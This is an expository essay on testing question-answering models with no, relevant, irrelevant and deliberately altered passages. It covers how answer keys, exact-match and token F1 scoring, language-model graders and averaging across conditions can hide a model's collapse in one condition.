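# Reporting question-answering results by context condition: what averages hide and what to show instead

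## How question answering is tested with different contexts

Question answering is the task of answering a question written in ordinary language. A language model can draw the answer from its parametric knowledge or from the context. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can answer from training alone, and is named after the parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. ("Knowledge" is a loose word for a network that predicts fragments of text, as Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) concede in a footnote to *DisentQA*, but the field uses it.) The context is the text that a user or a piece of software supplies with the question. If a user asks for the capital of France and supplies nothing else, the model can only rely on its training. If the prompt also includes an encyclopedia paragraph about Paris, the model might use either source, and the reply would look the same either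 way.

Researchers ask a model the same questions several times and change only the context. Each kind of context is a condition, and four are more or less standard: no passage; a relevant passage, from which a reader can work out the true answer; an irrelevant passage, which neither contains nor implies an answer; and an altered passage, which is a relevant passage edited to support a different answer. Each model therefore gets four scores, which a paper can report separately or average into one.

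### Good, useless and false passages

The conditions imitate ordinary use. In many systems, software searches a collection of documents before the model answers, picks the passages that best match the question and pastes them into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a model answer questions about events after its training or about a company's private files, but it also makes the answer depend on the search, which can miss relevant passages.

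Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, found that many of the Wikipedia paragraphs their search system returned did not contain the answer, though they were often on the right topic. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, used a language model to judge whether each passage held enough information to answer its question. They first checked the model against human labels on 115 difficult cases, and it was right 93% of the time. On Musique, a dataset whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of cases lacked enough information, even though the dataset supplies its own text snippets. Joren and colleagues call a mix of sufficient and insufficient passages inevitable in general-purpose RAG systems.

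Under their definition, a passage is sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even a false one. A system can therefore retrieve a sufficient passage and still end up with an error in the prompt. One common reason is that the passage is out of date. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) studies this problem for medicines, with questions drawn from the consumer leaflets of Australia's drug regulator and research abstracts from different years, some of which are outdated or contradict others. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) pairs each question with a correct business document, a false one, an outdated one and an off-target one. The outdated document can be identified only by its date.

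### One question under four conditions

Aharoni and colleagues use Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries with passages that answer them. For a query about which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the answer is Ukraine, and the passage lists Ukraine's seven neighbours. The researchers make four items from this one.

| Condition | Text supplied with the question | Answer the text supports | What the condition tests |
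|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | Parametric knowledge |
| Relevant | Ukraine and its seven neighbours | Ukraine | Use of good evidence |
| Irrelevant | A passage on the Ramayana, the Hindu epic about prince Rama | None | Resistance to distraction, or readiness to abstain |
| Altered | The same list of neighbours, with Brazil in Ukraine's place | Brazil | Which source prevails when passage and training disagree |

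The condition without a passage is the baseline for the other conditions. It also lets researchers sort questions by whether a model can answer them without context. In *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) call the questions a given model answers correctly this way "known" and the rest "unknown". The labels depend on the model, so a question about Belarus may be known for one model and unknown for another.

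The relevant condition is the ordinary reading test, but on its own it cannot show whether a model used the passage. A model that answers "Ukraine" may have used the list of neighbours, or it may have ignored the list and given the same answer it would have given without it. The altered passage distinguishes these cases, because a model that works from the text should now answer "Brazil", while one that works from training should still answer "Ukraine". Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, call this situation a knowledge conflict.

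The Ramayana passage has no bearing on eastern European borders, so a model that can name Ukraine with no passage should also be able to name it here. If accuracy drops below the no-passage baseline, the passage did harm. Some researchers instead want the model to abstain in this condition by replying "unanswerable", because the text doesn't contain the answer. Papers use different answer keys, the scoring rules for each condition, so they differ on which response counts as correct.

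The design only suits questions about the world in general. A question about what a story's narrator meant by a remark can't be answered without the story, so the no-context baseline can't measure anything. Shaier and colleagues exclude datasets of such questions for this reason.

### How researchers make altered passages

*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) observes that most datasets of knowledge conflicts are synthetic. Dataset builders either swap a name in an existing passage or have a language model write the contradiction.

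Longpre and colleagues automated the swap. Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaces that answer wherever it appears in the passage. Their corpus substitution policy picks a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, Taiwan replaces Germany in a sentence about the American declaration of war in 1917. Aharoni and colleagues used the same policy to produce the passage in which Brazil borders Poland. A type swap instead uses an answer of a different type to produce deliberate nonsense, such as the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. An alias swap changes only the wording, such as Saint Peter to Simon Peter, so it creates no conflict.

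Human graders looked at 80 to 100 examples of each kind. They judged 84% of the corpus substitutions grammatical in context, against 98% of the original passages. They also marked the words that answered the question, and their choice matched the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. The samples are small, so the nine-point gap is rough, but it suggests that even a careful human reader would score somewhat lower on altered passages than on the originals. Part of any model's drop between the two conditions may therefore be due to the passages.

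Another limitation of swapping is that it works only when the answer is a named entity. Aharoni and colleagues started with 85,540 training questions and produced altered versions of 30,653.

Language models can propose the replacement answer instead. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) show a model called T5 several questions, each with its real answer and a fake one, but leave the last fake answer blank for T5 to fill in. When the question asked for the country where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, T5 replaced Hungary with Russia. Li and colleagues discard replacements that are too long or too close to the original, and substitute the rest into the passage. Shaier and colleagues blank out the answer in the passage and have a small model fill the gap, up to ten times per question. *COFFEQA* (2026) has a model change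 the passage as little as possible while also updating any wording that depends grammatically on the old answer.

Recent work often drops the original passage. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) built false passages for 3,629 questions about dated news events. A language model wrote 96.8% of them directly, as fluent accounts of events that did not happen, while 2.3% have changed numbers and 0.9% have swapped names. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, a test on about 2,000 listed companies, Havaldar and Santus (2026) instead put the target company's name on another company's Wikipedia summary.

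These choices affect what a score in the altered condition means, so two papers that both report accuracy on "counterfactual" passages may have measured rather different things. The Brazil passage is obviously false. A model that still answers "Ukraine" may have ignored the passage, or the absurdity of the passage may have led it to fall back on its training, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly distinguishes incoherent swaps, which are recognizably implausible, from fluent contrary passages, which are not. In an earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues, models followed the fluent kind 96% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) varies plausibility by using an editing model to rewrite contradictions so that they are less believable.

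### How researchers choose irrelevant passages

A simple way to find a passage that doesn't answer the question is to draw one at random from the same dataset. Li and colleagues call such passages easy. Their hard passages are on the right topic, and sometimes about the people or places in the question, but do not entail an answer. They report that hard passages interfere more with models. Search engines also tend to return passages of this kind, because they select for topical match.

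Hard passages take more work to find. Li and colleagues get some from SQuAD 2.0, a reading dataset in which human annotators marked the questions that a passage cannot answer. For TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with retrieved documents, they keep documents that contain no known paraphrase of the answer. Petroni and colleagues use a more misleading kind of passage, which answers the same kind of question about someone else. For example, they pair a question about one person's birthplace with a text about another's, so the prompt contains a plausible wrong answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the contrast between irrelevant and neutral documents. For a question about the capital of France, the irrelevant document is a sentence about the capital of Canada, and the neutral one is about snow melting on hills.

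Checks on these passages mostly rely on string matching. A passage can contain the answer's name without supporting it as the answer, and it can imply an answer without naming it, as Lai and Huang point out. Li and colleagues tried treating every TriviaQA document that contained the answer as relevant, but found that a large share did not entail it. Such errors put some passages in the wrong condition, relevant or irrelevant, before any model is tested.

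### Where the design came from

Petroni and colleagues tested most of the context conditions in 2020. They gave BERT, an early language model from Google, fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, first without a passage and then with passages of several kinds: known to be related, retrieved by a search, generated by another model, or irrelevant. (They called the irrelevant ones "adversarial", a word that elsewhere can mean false.) Irrelevant passages lowered BERT's score by only half a point on average when special markers separated the passage from the question, but by 12.4 points when the two were run together. Longpre and colleagues added the altered passage in 2021. In November 2022, two groups independently combined the conditions. Li and colleagues wanted models that follow a relevant passage even when it contradicts their training and ignore an irrelevant one. Aharoni and colleagues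 trained a model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from its parameters. Li and colleagues mention that they heard of the other project while preparing their manuscript.

The design has stayed in use. CUB, a 2025 benchmark described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), has relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) adds self-contradictory and partly relevant passages. *Understanding QA generation* (2026) applies the comparison of original and altered passages to Bangla. Havaldar and Santus run six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, under four conditions that look like the standard four, but their "distraction" condition adds irrelevant material to a company summary instead of replacing it. Shaier and colleagues separate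 relevant passages that contain noise from wholly irrelevant ones, which seems right because only the former contain the answer. Readers comparing averages from two papers should first check that both averages cover the same conditions.

### One number for four conditions

There are two common ways to combine the four condition scores into one. The equal-weight average, or macro average, adds the scores and divides by four. The pooled average, or micro average, is the mean over all test items, so conditions with more items count for more.

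A pooled average and an equal-weight average agree when every condition has the same number of items. The test set of Aharoni and colleagues has 1,365 questions in every condition, because they kept only the questions for which the swap had worked. Their validation set, which they used during development, has 21,386 items in each of three conditions but only 7,698 with altered passages. The altered condition would make up a quarter of an equal-weight average and just under 11% of a pooled one. A model that did poorly on altered passages would therefore score higher on the pooled average, only because altered passages are harder to make and the set contains fewer of them.

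The choice of weights can change an average substantially, even within one context condition. Without any passage, BERT scored 10.5, 32.3 and 17.4 on the three datasets that Petroni and colleagues used. They weighted each dataset by its number of relation types and published an average of 30.5. Weighting the datasets equally gives 20.1.

The choice between the two averages matters less than which conditions are tested. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes extra training data that raised the model's scores on standard tests with long documents. But when the developers compared the same model with no documents and with irrelevant ones, the irrelevant ones cut its scores by 30–40%. Someone who read only the standard results would have seen an improvement. An average over four conditions includes the one with irrelevant documents, but readers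 may not be able to tell from the average that the model did badly there. That depends partly on scoring, because someone has to decide whether an answer such as "Brazil" is correct.

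## What counts as a correct answer in each condition

An answer key for these tests can't list only true answers. For example, Aharoni and colleagues count "Brazil" as correct when the passage replaces Ukraine with Brazil, even though Brazil does not border Belarus. Researchers fully agree on the correct answer in only one of the four conditions. When the passage is relevant, the model should give the true answer.

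### Three answer keys

In Li and colleagues' scheme, the model should follow a relevant passage even if it contradicts the model's training, and fall back on its training when the passage is irrelevant or missing. This scheme can be called a "fallback key."

Li and colleagues fine-tune their models, which means they train an existing model further on new examples. When the passage is irrelevant, falling back means giving the same answer as the original model gave with no passage, whether or not that answer is true. They write this target as M′(c + q) = M(q), where q is the question, c the passage, M the original model and M′ the fine-tuned one. If the original model had answered "Moldova", then "Moldova" would be the right response to the Ramayana passage and "Ukraine" would be wrong.

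The reason for this odd-looking choice is that a model trained to produce true answers next to passages that don't support them learns to disregard passages. Li and colleagues found that such models were more likely to ignore relevant passages too.

Aharoni and colleagues score their main model's two answers separately. The answer from context has to come from the passage, so it must be "unanswerable" when the passage is missing or irrelevant. The correct answer from training is "Ukraine" in every condition. They also trained models that give only one answer, and some of these had to abstain whenever the text held no answer. Those models are scored with an abstention key, which counts "Ukraine" in response to the Ramayana passage as an error.

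Shaier and colleagues apply different rules to known and unknown questions. For a known question, the model should give the true answer whether it sees an irrelevant passage or no passage. For an unknown question, they accept "unanswerable" or a wrong answer. They allow a wrong answer because a question counts as unknown only if the model got it wrong without a passage, and many models have no option to abstain. They add that the response should stay the same when an irrelevant passage appears, even if it is wrong, so their scoring measures consistency on questions where the model has no knowledge to test.

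| Condition | Fallback key | Abstention key | Split key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original model's answer | "Unanswerable" | True answer if known; otherwise a wrong answer or "unanswerable" |
| Relevant | True answer | True answer | True answer |
| Irrelevant | The original model's answer with no passage | "Unanswerable" | True answer if known; otherwise the same response as with no passage |
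| Altered | The passage's answer | The passage's answer | The passage's answer |

Suppose a model answers "Ukraine" with no passage, and researchers then add the Ramayana passage. If the model answers "Ukraine" again, it scores 1 under the fallback key and 0 under the abstention key. If it switches to "unanswerable", those scores are reversed. The split key gives the same scores as the fallback key here because this is a known question.

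Shaier and colleagues object to the word "unanswerable". They point out that a model may well have learned the answer in training, so the question isn't unanswerable in the way that some philosophical questions are. This is true, but an answer key can still count abstention as correct if "unanswerable" just means that the text does not answer the question. That key is useful to a user who wants every answer to have a source.

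The keys also differ in how easy they make the condition without a passage. Under the fallback key, a model with no extra training can't fail this condition, because its own answers are the key. Under the split key, answers to known questions are also correct by definition. An average that includes such a condition therefore includes points the model could not have missed.

### Should a model follow a false passage?

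All three keys reward "Brazil", but not everyone thinks a model should repeat what a false passage says.

Li and colleagues want models to follow the passage because retraining is expensive. Facts change, and a single fact may be mentioned many times in the training data, so it is hard to correct one without disturbing others. Writing corrections into the prompt would be far cheaper, but it only works if the model follows the prompt over its training. Shaier and colleagues similarly argue that a relevant passage should always take priority because the world keeps changing. In both arguments, the altered passage stands in for a newer and better source. The passage in the test is false, but the model cannot reliably distinguish a false passage from a recent correction.

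*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2024) gives a different reason. It distinguishes errors that contradict the world from errors that contradict the supplied text, and tests for the second kind with passages that defend false claims, such as that water freezes at 100 degrees Celsius. The prompt tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so a model that gives the real freezing point has not answered the question as posed, however unreliable the passage is.

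The opposite view is that a correct answer must be true even if it contradicts the context, because the source may be wrong and the user wants the truth. If a search returns an outdated leaflet and the model repeats an old dose from it, a patient would not consider the answer correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge this view and cite 2021 work by Pan and colleagues in which the context may be untrustworthy and the model should ignore it. The answer key would then require "Ukraine" in the altered condition as well.

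*Task Matters* applies both standards to the same kinds of passage. One task tells the model to use only the passage, and another tells it to use only its own knowledge, with the passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2 did poorly at both when the passage contradicted its training. In the own-knowledge task, it often followed the passage, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% when the passage agreed with its training to 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones. In the passage-only task, it often failed to follow the passage, scoring about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its training. An evaluator who applied the passage-only key to the own-knowledge task would have counted many of the model's errors as correct.

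The prompt's instruction seems to settle most disputes about which answer is correct. When a prompt says to use only the passage, the model should do so, and when a prompt asks for the model's own knowledge, a false passage should not change the answer. The hard case is a prompt that says neither. Shaier and colleagues gave their models a string containing the question and the context, without saying whether to prefer the context or their own knowledge. The smaller models had training examples to learn from, but GPT-4 had only the string. If GPT-4 answered "Ukraine" after reading that Brazil borders Belarus, it broke a rule to follow the passage that the prompt had never stated.

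An answer key could also depend on who wrote the passage. Li and colleagues suggest this as future work, with trusted passages ranked above the model's training and less trusted ones below it. The correct answer for the same altered text would then be "Brazil" if the text came from a trusted source and "Ukraine" if it did not.

The model could instead report both answers. Aharoni and colleagues imagine a system that tells the user what the external source supports and what its training supports. *Task Matters* includes two tasks in which the model should present both answers and explain the contradiction, so neither "Brazil" nor "Ukraine" is a complete response. Reporting both is probably most useful to a person who has to decide what to believe, but it is harder to score, and most tests of altered passages accept only one answer.

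### What an average can mean when the targets differ

Three imaginary models can each answer "Ukraine", the true answer, from training. The first always does so. The second answers from the passage and abstains when the passage contains no answer. The third also answers from the passage, but uses its training when the passage contains no answer. The table gives each model's average over the four conditions for this question, under the fallback key, the abstention key, and a true-answer key that requires "Ukraine" in every condition.

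| Behaviour | None | Relevant | Irrelevant | Altered | Fallback key | Abstention key | True-answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always from training | Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| From the passage, or abstains | Unanswerable | Ukraine | Unanswerable | Brazil | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| From the passage, or from training | Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine | Brazil | 100% | 50% | 75% |

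Each model gets a perfect average under one key and comes last or second under the others, although its responses never change. "Average accuracy" is a misleading name for these numbers, since most readers will take accuracy to mean the share of true answers, which only the true-answer key measures. Under the abstention key, a model can score 100% while giving the true answer in only one of the four conditions.

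I think the average is still meaningful, provided that the key appears next to it. Every condition score is a share of responses that fit the key, so the mean is too. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to answer only from approved documents and otherwise to decline. The abstention key is then a specification of the product, and the average measures how often the assistant meets it.

In their summary chart, Ming and colleagues combine three accuracies, each with a different correct answer: the word "unknown" when the passage lacks the answer, the word "conflict" when two documents disagree, and the false answer when the passage is altered. Each bar shows the three accuracies in separate colours, so readers can see each one as well as the total.

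An answer key is incomplete without the prompt, because instructions can affect scores too. In *FaithEval*, the prompt explains when to say "unknown" in one task and when to say "conflict" in another, so a gap between the two scores may come from the instruction as well as the passage. The instruction about conflicts also lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

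### Exact match and token F1

The two usual measures of whether a response matches the key's reference answer come from SQuAD. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, keeps a copy of the official scoring script for SQuAD 2.0. The script first normalises both texts by making them lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the normalised texts are identical and 0 otherwise.

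Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The script splits each text into words, or tokens, and counts how many they have in common. Precision P is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best score. It then averages over all the questions.

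Partial credit makes sense when a response is nearly right, such as "Gilmour" for "David Gilmour". With altered passages, it can reward a wrong answer, because the altered answer often shares words with the original. For example, if a passage correctly reports that the Warsaw Pact disbanded on 25 February 1991 and we change the year to 1995, the reference answer becomes "25 February 1995". A model that ignores the passage and answers "25 February 1991" from training gets an exact match of 0. But two of its three words match, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67.

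Suppose another model reads the passage and answers "1995". Its precision is 1, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.5, so the model that used the altered passage scores lower than the one that ignored it. "Brazil" and "Ukraine" share no words, so the problem doesn't arise there, but it can arise with dates, people who share a surname, and organisations whose names begin with "University of". The size of the error depends on the mix of answer types in the altered condition. One remedy is to score each response against the original answer as well. "25 February 1991" would then get 1.0 against the original and 0.67 against the altered reference, which would show that the model gave the original answer.

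### Wordy responses

Exact match has the opposite weakness, because any extra word makes an answer count as wrong. This mattered little for older question-answering systems, which copied a short span from the passage, but chat models tend to answer in sentences. Shaier and colleagues had two annotators read 100 responses from GPT-3.5, who judged that 28% answered the question. The model's exact-match averages with relevant passages were 0.4% on SQuAD and 2.5% on AdversarialQA, a set of questions that people wrote to defeat existing models. Exact match apparently counted almost all of the model's correct answers as wrong.

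Some researchers use looser rules. For altered passages, Li and colleagues accept a response that contains more than 80% of the words in the reference answer, not counting stop words such as "of" and "is". They chose this rule because they had no list of alternative wordings for their invented answers. Ming and colleagues accept any response that mentions the reference answer. The table applies all four rules to the Warsaw Pact case, where the altered reference is "25 February 1995".

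| Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Over 80% of answer words | Mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 1995 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 February 1991 | 0 | 0.67 | No | No |
| 25 February 1991, not 25 February 1995 | 0 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| 1995 | 0 | 0.50 | No | No |
| According to the passage, the Pact was disbanded on 25 February 1995 | 0 | 0.46 | Yes | Yes |

The looser rules correctly accept the full sentence at the bottom and reject the plain 1991 answer, but they also accept a response that mentions the passage's date only to reject it. A model that disputes a passage is rather likely to respond this way, so the looser rules could credit it with following a passage it contradicted. Token F1 is even worse here because it ranks both 1991 answers above both imperfect 1995 answers.

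These errors may be more common in some conditions than in others, which would make them matter more. For example, a model might answer in two words when the passage agrees with what it learned in training and in two sentences when it does not. Its exact-match score would then drop partly because its answering style changed.

### Scoring abstentions

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 in *Know What You Don't Know*. They hired people to write unanswerable questions that looked like the answerable ones and had a tempting wrong answer in the text. For one passage, which lists several conservation measures, the writer asked for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting that the passage mentions but doesn't name. The tempting answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is in the same sentence.

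SQuAD 2.0 uses an abstention key. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0, for both exact match and F1. F1 gives no partial credit here because a refusal has no words to overlap with. About half of the wrong answers that systems and humans gave to these questions exactly matched the tempting ones, but they score 0 like any other guess. The treaty's real name also scores 0, even if a model has learned it. The dataset provides no true answers for its unanswerable questions, so scoring them by the split key would require writing some. Shaier and colleagues avoided the dataset for that reason.

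The development set has 11,873 questions, of which 5,945 (50.1%) are unanswerable. A system that always abstains therefore scores 50.1% overall. The script also reports the two groups separately, and there the same system scores 100% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the answerable ones.

| System | All questions | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 50.1% | 0% | 100% |
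| Answers every answerable question perfectly, never abstains | 49.9% | 100% | 0% |

On the test set, where slightly fewer questions are unanswerable, a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried got 66.3, and humans got 89.5. As the researchers note, that system's score was closer to that of always abstaining than to that of humans. They also inspected 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that the passage did answer 7 of them.

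The decision to abstain has its own F1 score, which is easy to confuse with token F1. It measures how well the system sorts questions into answerable and unanswerable, and ignores the wording of its answers. If "unanswerable" is the class of interest, precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstained. Constant abstention on the development set has a precision of 50.1% and a recall of 100%, for a classifier F1 of 66.7%, but its average token F1 is 50.1%. The best real system had a token F1 of 67.6% on the same questions, so a reader who confused the two measures could conclude that a system that never answers is almost as good. If "answerable" is the class of interest, constant abstention has a recall of zero.

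The balance between scores on answerable and unanswerable questions also depends on the threshold for abstaining. The systems in the SQuAD 2.0 experiments estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when it exceeded the threshold. A low threshold raises the score on unanswerable questions and lowers it on answerable ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 on the development set and used it on the test set. The evaluation script can also search for the best threshold on the data it is scoring, which inflates the score if that data is the test set.

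The wording of a refusal can change the score. The Hugging Face script counts only an empty response as a refusal, so a model that writes "unanswerable" scores 0 on a question where it was right to abstain. Aharoni and colleagues required the word "unanswerable". Ming and colleagues asked for "unknown" and compared a strict count of that word with a looser count of similar phrases. The two counts differed by less than one percentage point for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the prompt had told the models what to write.

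Li and colleagues use SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions differently. Their fallback key requires the original model's answer, but their test only checks that the model did not take its response from the passage. A response passes if less than half of its words appear in the passage, again excluding stop words. In one example, the question is how British art survived in Normandy, and the passage is about Norman art in Britain. "Stonework or metalwork" fails because it comes from the passage. "In museums" passes, although the test does not check whether it is true or whether the original model would have given that answer.

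"Ukraine", "Moldova" and "unanswerable" would all pass this test with the Ramayana passage, although the fallback key accepts only one of them. The test can also fail a correct answer, because a model that gives the true answer from training will look as if it had copied when an irrelevant passage happens to contain the same words. The score is best read as how often a model avoids copying from irrelevant passages, which is much less than the key requires.

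### Language models as graders

A person could easily grade the Warsaw Pact responses, but human grading is slow, so many researchers now use another language model. The model is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and marks the response correct or incorrect. This works fairly well for wordy responses. The altered condition poses a new problem, because the reference answer is false and the grader may have learned the true one.

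In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen graders on questions from four datasets. For each question, they kept the original reference answer and made a false one. They then generated two full-sentence responses, one to match each reference, and showed the graders all four combinations of response and reference. The correct verdict depends only on whether the response matches the reference shown. Accuracy with false references therefore averages two cases, one where the grader should accept the response that matches the false reference and one where it should reject the response with the true answer.

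These are the results for SciQ, a set of school science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type:

| Grader | Accuracy with original references | Accuracy with false references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A grader that rejected every response would score 50% with false references. Llama-3.3-70B scored less, so it must also have accepted the true answer against a false reference in more than a quarter of cases. Lee and colleagues report that the most severe drop came when the response matched the false reference, as it does when a model follows an altered passage. For example, the model answers "Brazil", the reference is "Brazil", and the grader marks it wrong. The model's score in the altered condition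 then collapses because of grading errors.

The cause seems to be that the reference conflicts with what the grader learned in training. When Lee and colleagues used a reference that matched the answer the grader would have given, the gap nearly disappeared. More plausible false answers also did less damage. GPT-4o scored 77.1% with them on SciQ, compared with 49.8% with random ones. This is a problem for the widely used corpus substitution method, which puts random answers of the same type into altered passages.

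Lee and colleagues tried detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, but none solved the problem. Larger graders were not reliably better. In their own tests, GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points across four datasets and two kinds of false answer, which makes it hard to accept their claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of grading by language models. The problem looks serious for GPT-4o and many open models but small for at least one stronger grader, so altered-condition scores are hard to interpret unless the paper names the grader.

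*Task Matters* reports the same weakness in a grader and avoids it by making most of its tasks multiple-choice questions with four options. Shaier and colleagues use multiple choice for some of their datasets, and keep the original answer among the options when they alter the passage, so a model that ignores the passage can still pick it. With multiple choice, no grader has to interpret a sentence, and accidental word overlap can't affect the score. However, a model that guesses at random among four options scores 25%, while a random reply to an open question scores almost nothing. In *FaithEval*, Ming and colleagues provide three to five options in the altered condition and none in the other two tasks, so random guessing would score between 20% and 33% in the altered condition and close to zero elsewhere.

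## How an average hides a collapse in one condition

Once researchers have settled on an answer key and a scoring rule, they have one score for each condition. An average combines these by giving each score a weight. If $s_k$ is the score in condition $k$, from 0 to 100, and $w_k$ is its weight, the average $A$ over $K$ conditions is

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad \text{where} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

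An equal-weight average gives each of the $K$ conditions a weight of $1/K$. A pooled average weights condition $k$ by its share of the $N$ test items, $n_k / N$.

### How low the worst score can be

A condition's score collapses when it falls much further than the average. If the score for condition $k$, which has weight $w_k$, falls by $d$ points and the others don't change, the average falls by $w_k d$ points. With four equally weighted conditions, a 60-point fall in one lowers the average by 15 points. For example, a model might go from handling 90% of irrelevant passages correctly to handling 30%, while its average falls from 85 to 70. Readers who see only the average would notice the drop but would probably assume the model had become somewhat worse at everything.

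A collapse is harder to see in an average when the condition has a smaller weight. Altered passages make up just under 11% of the validation set that Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues built for *DisentQA*, so the same 60-point fall would lower a pooled average by only 6.4 points. Gains in other conditions can also cancel the fall. If the other three conditions each rise by 20 points, the equal-weight average doesn't change.

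Suppose a paper gives only the equal-weight average. The $K$ scores must add up to $K \cdot A$, and the other $K - 1$ scores can't exceed 100 each, so the worst score has a lower limit:

$$s_{\min} \ge \max\bigl(0,\; K \cdot A - 100(K-1)\bigr)$$

The table shows the lowest score that each average allows.

| Equal-weight average | Two conditions | Three conditions | Four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
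| 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four conditions, a model that averages 80 could score 20 in one of them, and a model that averages 75 could score 0. Researchers add conditions to make a test more thorough, but each new one makes the average less informative about the worst case.

A condition with weight $w$ in a pooled average can have a score of zero whenever the average is at most $100(1 - w)$. On the validation set above, a model could score 89 overall while getting every altered passage wrong.

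*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls the arithmetic mean, which weights every test equally, the default in prominent suites of language tasks or exam subjects such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. It also works out what a developer needs to do to top such a ranking. A model that trails the leader by 5 points on an average of four tests needs 20 more points in total to catch up, and they can come from any of the tests. The developer can therefore work on whichever test is easiest to improve and leave the worst one alone.

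### A collapse on irrelevant passages

In one example, Neeman and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on Natural Questions and scored it by exact match on 1,365 test questions in each condition. Two of their models give a single answer and should abstain when the text doesn't contain one. They trained both on equal numbers of examples with a relevant passage, a random irrelevant passage and no passage. The second model's training data also included altered passages but was otherwise the same.

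| Training data | Relevant | Altered | None | Irrelevant | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, none, irrelevant | 80.81 | 69.30 | 100.00 | 27.69 | 69.45 |
| The same, plus altered | 78.32 | 84.98 | 100.00 | 99.34 | 90.66 |

Neeman and colleagues report the conditions separately and publish no average. The last column is simple arithmetic on their scores.

The first model abstained on only 378 of the 1,365 questions with irrelevant passages, although it had seen tens of thousands of such cases in training. Its accuracy is close to its average of 69.45 only on altered passages, so someone who read only the average might mistake it for a model that is mediocre in every condition. With relevant passages, it is slightly better than the second model.

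The second model's average is 21.21 points higher than the first's. The irrelevant condition adds 17.91 points to this lead and the altered condition adds 3.92, while the relevant condition subtracts 0.62. Most of the lead therefore comes from one condition, which readers could not tell from the two averages.

The 90.66 is misleading in a different way, because it is higher than the second model's scores with relevant and altered passages. A user who supplies a good passage can expect the right answer about 78% of the time, not 91%. The average is higher because the model almost always abstains when it should, and abstaining is correct in half of the conditions. One of those conditions, having no passage, is very easy, and both models get 25 points of their average from it. Without it, the averages would be 59.27 and 87.55, and the gap between them would grow from 21 points to 28.

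Even an average of two conditions can hide a failure. The paper defines "answerability" as accuracy in abstaining when the passage is missing or random, so a single score for this ability would have been reasonable. The first model's score would be 63.8, which is far from its score in either condition, because the model always abstains when the passage is missing but usually fails to when it is random. This failure is visible only because the researchers reported the two scores separately.

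The models that give two answers, one from the passage and one from training, show the same pattern. The 11-billion-parameter version correctly abstained on 35.60% of irrelevant passages when trained without altered passages, and on 99.49% when trained with them. Neeman and colleagues examined the 879 failures behind the lower score. In all of them, the model gave the same response for both answers, and in 176 that response came from the irrelevant passage. They conclude that the model had not learned to separate the two sources and was often copying its answer from training.

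They also trained T5-Large, a version with 770 million parameters, and write that the larger models did better in all cases, but their tables include a counterexample. When trained to give two answers without altered passages, T5-Large abstained correctly on 63.81% of irrelevant passages, far more than the larger model. Its equal-weight average is 76.83, against 70.11 for the larger model. The larger model scores higher only with relevant passages, by 80.22 to 77.14.

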